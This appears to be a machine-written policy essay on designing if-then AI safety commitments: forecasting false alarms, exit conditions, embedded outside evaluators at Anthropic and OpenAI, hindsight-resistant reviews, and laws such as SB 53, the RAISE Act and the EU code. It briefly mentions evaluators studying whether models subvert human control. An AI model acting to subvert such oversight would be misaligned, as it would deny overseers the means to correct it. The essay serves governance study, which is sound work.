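People judge an alarm partly by the burden it puts on them, so a company's first response should do little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. At the lowest alarm level, the company might only test more often, hire security staff, and build filters without switching them on. This preparation saves time if the danger proves real and wastes some staff hours if it doesn't.

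Filters are a good next step because engineers can narrow them once they are running, as Anthropic did in 2025. But governments that bought swine flu vaccine had fewer options once the doses arrived. The health regulations apply a related principle by requiring the Director-General to consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people well enough.

A measure that one company can easily afford can ruin another. Painter describes a developer with fewer than 30 employees that might have to stop all its research to meet the security requirements in a typical framework. Cheaper security tools would let a company like this respond to the same trigger with far less resentment. Painter also finds that a written commitment makes companies hire security staff earlier, because their leaders can see that missing safeguards might delay a new model.

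Starting with a small response is risky when a mistake can't be undone. For example, a company can't take back a model's weights once people have copied them. Holding back the weights while tests continue is a modest response even when the evidence is weak, because the company can still publish them a month later. The delay can still hurt a company whose business depends on open models. A paid service needs less caution if the company can restrict it overnight.

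### Expiry dates and rules for stepping down

WHO damaged its credibility by keeping Phase 6, its highest pandemic alert level, in force for H1N1 flu until August 2010. Officials often find an alert easier to raise than to end. In February 2020, when WHO rated the global risk from an Ebola outbreak in Congo as low, its Emergency Committee worried that ending the public health emergency of international concern would reduce attention to the response. That fear was reasonable for people who needed money and staff, but if officials prolong an emergency to hold attention, people learn less about the danger from the declaration.

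The health regulations partly address this. The Director-General's temporary recommendations expire after three months. They can be renewed for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. The emergency itself has no expiry date, but under the 2024 amendments it ends when the event no longer meets the definition of an emergency. The Director-General may then issue further recommendations to prevent a recurrence or detect one quickly, so the response can shrink without stopping all at once.

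Renewing recommendations need not weaken the response to a real threat. WHO issued recommendations on the 2026 Ebola epidemic in August and updated them on 27 November (WHO, 2026). Ten days before the update, it had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026), which made it clear that the review did not mean the danger had passed.

Automatic expiry suits health alerts, because officials may be tempted to keep them going. An AI company is tempted to end its safeguards early, because they cost money and drive away customers. If the safeguards lapsed on a fixed date, the company could simply wait for them to end. It would do better to commit to a review on that date and keep the safeguards until it meets a published exit condition.

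Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement set a condition for removing the safeguards but no date for deciding whether the model met it, while the November delay has a date but no standard.

Exit conditions will also be hard to write, because there are fewer and fewer tests that models fail. Painter describes research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. By early 2025, models did about as well on them as people given two hours. He expects companies to rely less on showing that a model lacks an ability and more on showing that their safeguards work, and suggests that records of use or incident reports could replace some tests. A company may therefore end a high alert because its safeguards have improved, even though its model is as capable as before.

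### Publishing the expected number of false alarms

Companies that fire triggers on weak evidence should expect most of them to look needless, and they can say so before the first one fires. Suppose a company estimates that each firing has a 20 percent chance of meeting a real threat, and that real threats become visible. The chance that the first three all look needless is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51 percent.

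People who have not heard this forecast will judge the three alarms by whatever they assumed instead.

| Share of alarms that people expect to be real | Chance that the first three all look needless |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 51.2% |
| 5% | 85.7% |

Three needless alarms will look like near-proof of incompetence to a minister who assumed that four alarms in five would be real. If the minister had heard the 20 percent forecast, the same result would seem about as likely as a coin landing heads. It is still some evidence against the company's trigger, because a bad trigger would produce it more often. If only 2 percent of the company's alarms were real, the first three would all look needless 94 percent of the time. Someone who began by thinking the 2 percent and 20 percent rates equally likely should now put the chance of a bad trigger at about 65 percent, which is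 a good reason to check the tests but a poor reason to abolish the rule.

The forecast should also account for threats that safeguards stop. If safeguards stop half of the real threats without leaving a visible trace, each alarm has a 90 percent chance of looking needless, and the chance of three in a row rises to 73 percent. Flaws shared across the tests also make such a run more likely. If the company's test is equally likely to be sound, with 40 percent of its alarms real, or useless, with none real, the average is still 20 percent, but the chance of three needless alarms in a row rises to 61 percent.

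In October 1992, after a moderate earthquake at Parkfield, California, the US Geological Survey announced a 37 percent chance of a larger one within 72 hours. None came, but the agency had already told people that this was the more likely outcome. The expected earthquake struck in 2004 without any such warning, so stating the probability well did not make up for seismologists' limited ability to predict earthquakes.

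*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority keep a registry in which companies and agencies file their if-then plans in advance, including the triggers, the actions and the resources set aside for them. Each filing would carry a date, so a company could not invent its forecast of false alarms after an embarrassing one. Mengesha warns that false positives "erode credibility and generate pressure to relax standards", and a dated forecast would at least show whether there had been more of them than expected.

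A low forecast can excuse a long run of needless alarms. If each alarm is given a 20 percent chance of being warranted, the probability of an unbroken run of needless alarms doesn't fall below 5 percent until the 14th, and an AI company is unlikely to fire that many major triggers soon. Outsiders will therefore have to judge the reasoning behind each alarm as well as the company's forecasting score. Stating a probability helped people make better decisions in the road-salt experiment, but nobody has tested whether publishing a false-alarm forecast would calm legislators.

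### A three-level commitment on biological misuse

The following example combines these features in a commitment that a company might adopt for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The figures are illustrative. The 10 percent at Level 3 is taken from Karnofsky's definition of a substantial chance.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test result** | The model answers hard written questions about the work | Experts cannot rule out that it would help a novice in the laboratory | With its help, more than 10 percent of novices complete a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon |
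| **Safeguards** | Monthly tests; filters built but left off | Filters switched on, with exemptions for vetted biologists; tighter protection of the weights | No general release and no training of a more capable model |
| **Review** | After six months | Every three months | Every 30 days |
| **Exit condition** | The model fails two rounds of harder tests | A large trial finds no serious help to novices | Outside testers fail to get past the filters or reach the weights; the model then returns to Level 2 |
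| **Expected share of real threats** | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The company would rate likely harm separately at each level. If criminals could already get the same advice from a free model, filters would prevent less harm, and the company might choose narrower ones. It would still have to publish the test result and explain the choice. At Level 2, acting on a 20 percent chance is worthwhile if the burden of the safeguards is less than a fifth of the harm they would prevent, before counting any effect on later responses. Filters could plausibly meet that standard, but a long halt to training might not.

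Suppose that three successive models reach Level 2 in 18 months, and no one finds evidence that any of them would have helped an attacker. A critic calls the filters a waste. The company can reply that its forecast made this outcome slightly more likely than not, but it should also disclose the burden on users by publishing, at each review, how many harmless requests the filters blocked. If that number exceeded a limit set in advance, the company would have to narrow the filters within 30 days, even if it could not yet leave Level 2.

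Leaving Level 2 would require an expensive trial. A rough calculation from the 2026 laboratory trial's results suggests that a study with a good chance of detecting a doubling in novices' success rate would need about 300 people per group, four times as many as that trial had. By the time it finished, the company would probably be selling a newer model. Several companies could share the cost of one large trial, or the company could keep the filters and work on making them less of a nuisance.

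Level 3 would require a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. A company might be slow to run a test that could stop its own work, so the commitment would need a deadline, such as 60 days after a model reaches Level 2. If the company missed the deadline, it would have to treat the model as though it had reached Level 3. The rule would give companies a reason to test quickly, but some halts would occur only because the laboratory work took longer than the deadline allowed.

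### When more levels make things worse

Each extra level gives people something else to argue about and another reason to wait. An assessor who suspects that a model belongs at Level 3 can choose Level 2 and feel that the company has done something. WHO's internal grades may have had this effect on the Ebola response in 2014. Letting assessors skip levels is the best protection. If the first test of a new model shows that it can guide a novice through the work, assessors should not have to keep it at Level 1 for six months first.

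People can also stop noticing a low alert level if it is never lifted. Between 2002 and 2011 the United States rated the threat of terrorism on a five-colour scale, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The government replaced the scale with alerts that had an end date. In 2015 it added a milder notice, the bulletin, because the existing alert levels were too high for the general warnings it wanted to give.

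Mpox is a more serious warning. Cases were rising in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2023, and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact. Els Torreele, who wrote a report on the disease for an independent panel, said that many alarm bells had rung but "nobody was really listening" until August 2024, when WHO and the African Union's health agency declared emergencies (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*). An intermediate alert might also have been ignored. Ravelo notes that an earlier committee reviewing the regulations had warned that a middle level would not make countries act on WHO's advice.

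But the signals in 2023 did not require anyone to act. A formal alert that released money for vaccines and tests might have worked better, and the 2016 committee's manual would have spelled out such consequences. The lowest level of an AI commitment also needs specified consequences. If a company reaches Level 1 and nobody has to start a test, build a filter or report a result by a certain date, staff will soon learn to ignore that level.

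## Who decides, who reviews and what keeps a commitment in force

A threshold with clear consequences may never take effect if the company that would bear them decides when they apply. Anthropic's policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, set the threshold for automated AI research at two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

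The public statement was defensible, but it left readers thinking the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff believed.

### Who declares that a threshold has been crossed

Companies currently make nearly all of these findings. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff when it cleared Claude Opus 4.6 on automated AI research in February 2026, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. The staff knew the work better than any outsider, but their employer had a stake in the answer.

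In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set thresholds as well as check them, as independent bodies do for food and medicines.

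Outsiders need a standard to check against, however. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature and wants companies to publish their evidence so that standards can develop. Her objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for a rule such as "more than 10 percent of novices complete the task", because an evaluator can count how many novices succeed.

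The company and an outside evaluator could share the decision. Either could trigger the response, and both would have to agree to lift it. Suppose each would overlook a real crossing 30 percent of the time and wrongly report one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both overlook a real crossing only 9 percent of the time, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 19 percent. In practice they would share much of their data, so both changes would be smaller. For filters, missing fewer real crossings is worth the extra false alarms. For a halt to training, a second evaluator should probably have to confirm the finding within a few weeks.

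Unlike either of them, a public body can demand documents and bind every company at once. But it is easier for lawmakers to weaken, so it makes sense for it to receive findings from independent evaluators instead of being the only source of findings.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Until then outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

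METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The main terms of these arrangements are reported in the evaluators' announcements, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

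| Evaluator | Work | What it may publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people with access like that of the company's own risk teams | Its findings, with no company veto | Redactions in preset categories, which Anthropic interprets |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert control | Two reports | Redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
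| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks from early December, studying OpenAI's alignment tests | A report on released models only | Approval of staff, access and redactions |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its findings | Redactions of confidential material |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work proceeds | Redactions of confidential material |

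OpenAI can also ask for publication to wait, under the disclosure periods in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Anthropic's terms for reviewers have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an earlier agreement that allowed the company to veto the review or redact any part of it, but the company did neither.

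OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage an employee with something awkward to report. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI responded that it expects to deepen the relationships and that the industry has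 no standards yet for this kind of work.

The redaction rules have already been seriously tested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which evidence it could and could not discuss.

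That right is valuable because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. It would help less after an expensive false alarm, when critics would demand the evidence itself, as they did when WHO hid the names of its advisers. Transluce has a partial answer, because its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. Giving the full version to a government office would be more convincing, since the office would not be part of the company.

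Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. The team was also small. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts it at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

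Gyges wrote in September, before METR contradicted its host over the threshold for automated research, but the objection about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

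### Named people and fixed criteria

When a company or public body appoints people to judge a threshold, it should publish their names, funding, shareholdings, past employers and close personal ties. If these facts come out after a costly decision, people will see them as the reason for it. AI safety is a small field, so a rule against every connection would exclude most of the people who understand the tests, but some ties should still disqualify a candidate. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Naming people exposes them to lobbying, which was WHO's reason for keeping names secret, but they can still deliberate in private.

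The criteria need to be chosen as carefully as the people who apply them. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline was 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't measure Anthropic's threshold directly, but they show that anyone who chooses the method after seeing the data can get a result above or below two.

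A commitment should therefore specify in advance the data, the baseline, the calculation and what happens when the threshold falls inside the range of uncertainty. METR's figures would fire a trigger that requires only the upper end of the range to pass two, but not one that requires the lower end to pass it. People who favour early triggers would choose the first rule, and people who want triggers to fire rarely would choose the second, but either choice is easier to defend if the company made it before the result came in.

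### Reviewing the decision on what people knew

Even fair-minded reviewers find it hard to ignore the outcome. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group learned that the flood had happened, and most judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. A procedure meant to reduce this hindsight bias made no significant difference. The experiment didn't test a case where no disaster came, but there the same bias would presumably make reviewers judge those who acted too harshly.

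Telling reviewers to disregard hindsight is therefore unlikely to be enough. It would be better to control the order in which they see the evidence. On the day a trigger fires, the company could seal a dated record of the test results, its estimate of the danger, the alternatives it considered and any dissent. Reviewers would read this record and write down their own estimate and the response they would have chosen before looking at what happened later. They will have followed the news, so they cannot be fully blind to the outcome, but they would have to commit to a view of the original evidence.

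For the ASL-3 safeguards, reviewers would ask in the first stage whether Anthropic could reasonably have ruled out danger in May 2025. They would use the 2026 laboratory trial only in the second stage, when considering whether to keep the filters. The commitment should also set the review date, perhaps six months after the trigger, so that the review takes place whether or not anyone is angry.

Air accident investigation is the best working model. Under international aviation rules, its only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975 because it may have to criticise the department's regulators. The board can compel evidence. Manufacturers and airlines join investigations to supply expertise, but their lawyers and insurers cannot take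 part, and the board alone decides the probable cause. Nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The board cannot order changes, but the department must answer its recommendations within 90 days.

An AI version would need the same legal power to obtain test results and internal messages, as well as protection for people who speak candidly. It would also need funding that does not come from the AI companies, and engineers who could earn far more working for those companies. Embedded evaluators could give evidence but should not review decisions they helped make. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's current policy is much narrower, because it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its judgement was sound.

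An AI board would also need a wider remit than air investigators, who usually start from a crash or a near miss. It would have to study alarms after which nothing happened as well. The closest parallel in aviation is a pilot who diverts a flight because of a faulty smoke warning. Investigators would examine the sensor, and few people would conclude that the pilot should have flown on. Speed is a harder problem. A full air investigation often takes more than a year, and an AI company may replace the model several times in that period, so the board would need to issue interim advice within weeks.

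### Promises, boards and bonds

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the promise was public, and Mowshowitz notes that the company can still change its policy at any time. If a company had to announce a weaker rule 90 days before it took effect, outsiders would have time to object. If the company also could not weaken a rule while the conditions that trigger it were met, it could not escape a particular model's safeguards by rewriting them.

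Board approval adds a second set of people who must agree. Williams and Freund suggest requiring it before a company deploys any model above a certain level of capability. But most directors answer to the same investors as the executives. Employees may be a better check on quiet evasion. Anthropic gives its unredacted Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance, who can report suspected violations anonymously.

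Contracts can give companies a financial reason to keep their promises. Mengesha proposes that companies post bonds or take out insurance, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when a declared trigger was met. Governments could also favour companies with good plans when they buy AI services. A bond only deters a company from breaking its promise if losing the bond would cost more than keeping the promise, so a bond to enforce a long pause at a leading company would have to be enormous. Bonds are more realistic for duties such as running a test on time.

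### What the laws require at a threshold

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025; the Commission gained powers to enforce the underlying law in August 2026 |
| **Main duties fall on** | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Companies that sign and whose models pose "systemic risk" |
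| **Who sets the thresholds** | The company | The company | The company, within the code's requirements |
| **Response at a threshold** | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Go ahead only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
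| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards they apply. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not specify the thresholds or safeguards, but a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. This makes a voluntary if-then commitment enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. A material change can take effect immediately, and the company then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

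The $1 million fine is also small, since a company with just enough revenue to fall under the main duties takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory obligations. Promises that appear only in the RSP may therefore have less legal protection than readers assume.

The EU code comes closest to compelling a response. A signatory must define in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, or soon will, the company must reduce the risk before proceeding, which can mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. The company must also normally use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act requires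 even companies that do not sign to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or recall a model, a power that neither American law expressly gives a regulator.

None of the three fixes a capability at which a named safeguard becomes compulsory.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90 percent and brought the act close to SB 53.

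Federal attempts to override the states have achieved less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws, though Congress could. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who favours national rules over state ones, was preparing an AI bill, and that the Democrat Sam Liccardo would not co-sponsor it. The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay rules for high-risk uses of AI, but left the duties behind the code in place.

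### How firmly to bind

The American record suggests that stricter AI laws are harder to enact. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on risky releases. The laws that were enacted mostly hold companies to rules they choose themselves. A stricter law might have prevented more retreats, but only if it had been enacted.

Firm rules can also preserve errors. Anthropic once defined its next threshold for automated research as a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and in 2026 it replaced that definition with one based on the pace of progress. If a statute had contained the first version, companies might still be testing for it. The saccharin affair shows what can happen when a law leaves officials no room for judgement. Looser rules make it tempting to retreat, and they can also make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which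 groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold lay, even though they wanted to cooperate. Companies deciding whether to slow down together face a similar problem, and a clear public number would help them.

The best compromise is probably to put the procedure into law and leave the numbers in documents that can change. A statute could require a named outside evaluator, a sealed record, a dated review and 90 days' notice of any weaker rule, without specifying how many novices must succeed at a laboratory task.

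Requiring notice before a commitment is changed does some harm when the change is a good one, because it delays the change. Suppose that delaying a sensible correction does 1 unit of harm, while stopping an opportunistic retreat prevents 10. Notice is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 11 proposed changes (about 9 percent) are opportunistic. If notice stops only one such retreat in five, its average benefit per retreat falls to 2 units, and the opportunistic share must exceed a third. Notice is therefore worth much more if someone, such as a regulator, can block a bad change than if outsiders can only complain.

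Making rules harder to weaken than to strengthen may also discourage companies from strengthening them, for fear of being stuck with a mistake. Allowing temporary suspensions in an emergency would reduce that fear. For instance, if filters stopped doctors from getting help during an epidemic, the company could suspend the filters for 30 days with the outside evaluator's consent and a published reason. The filters would then come back on automatically unless the company had completed the normal procedure for changing the rule.
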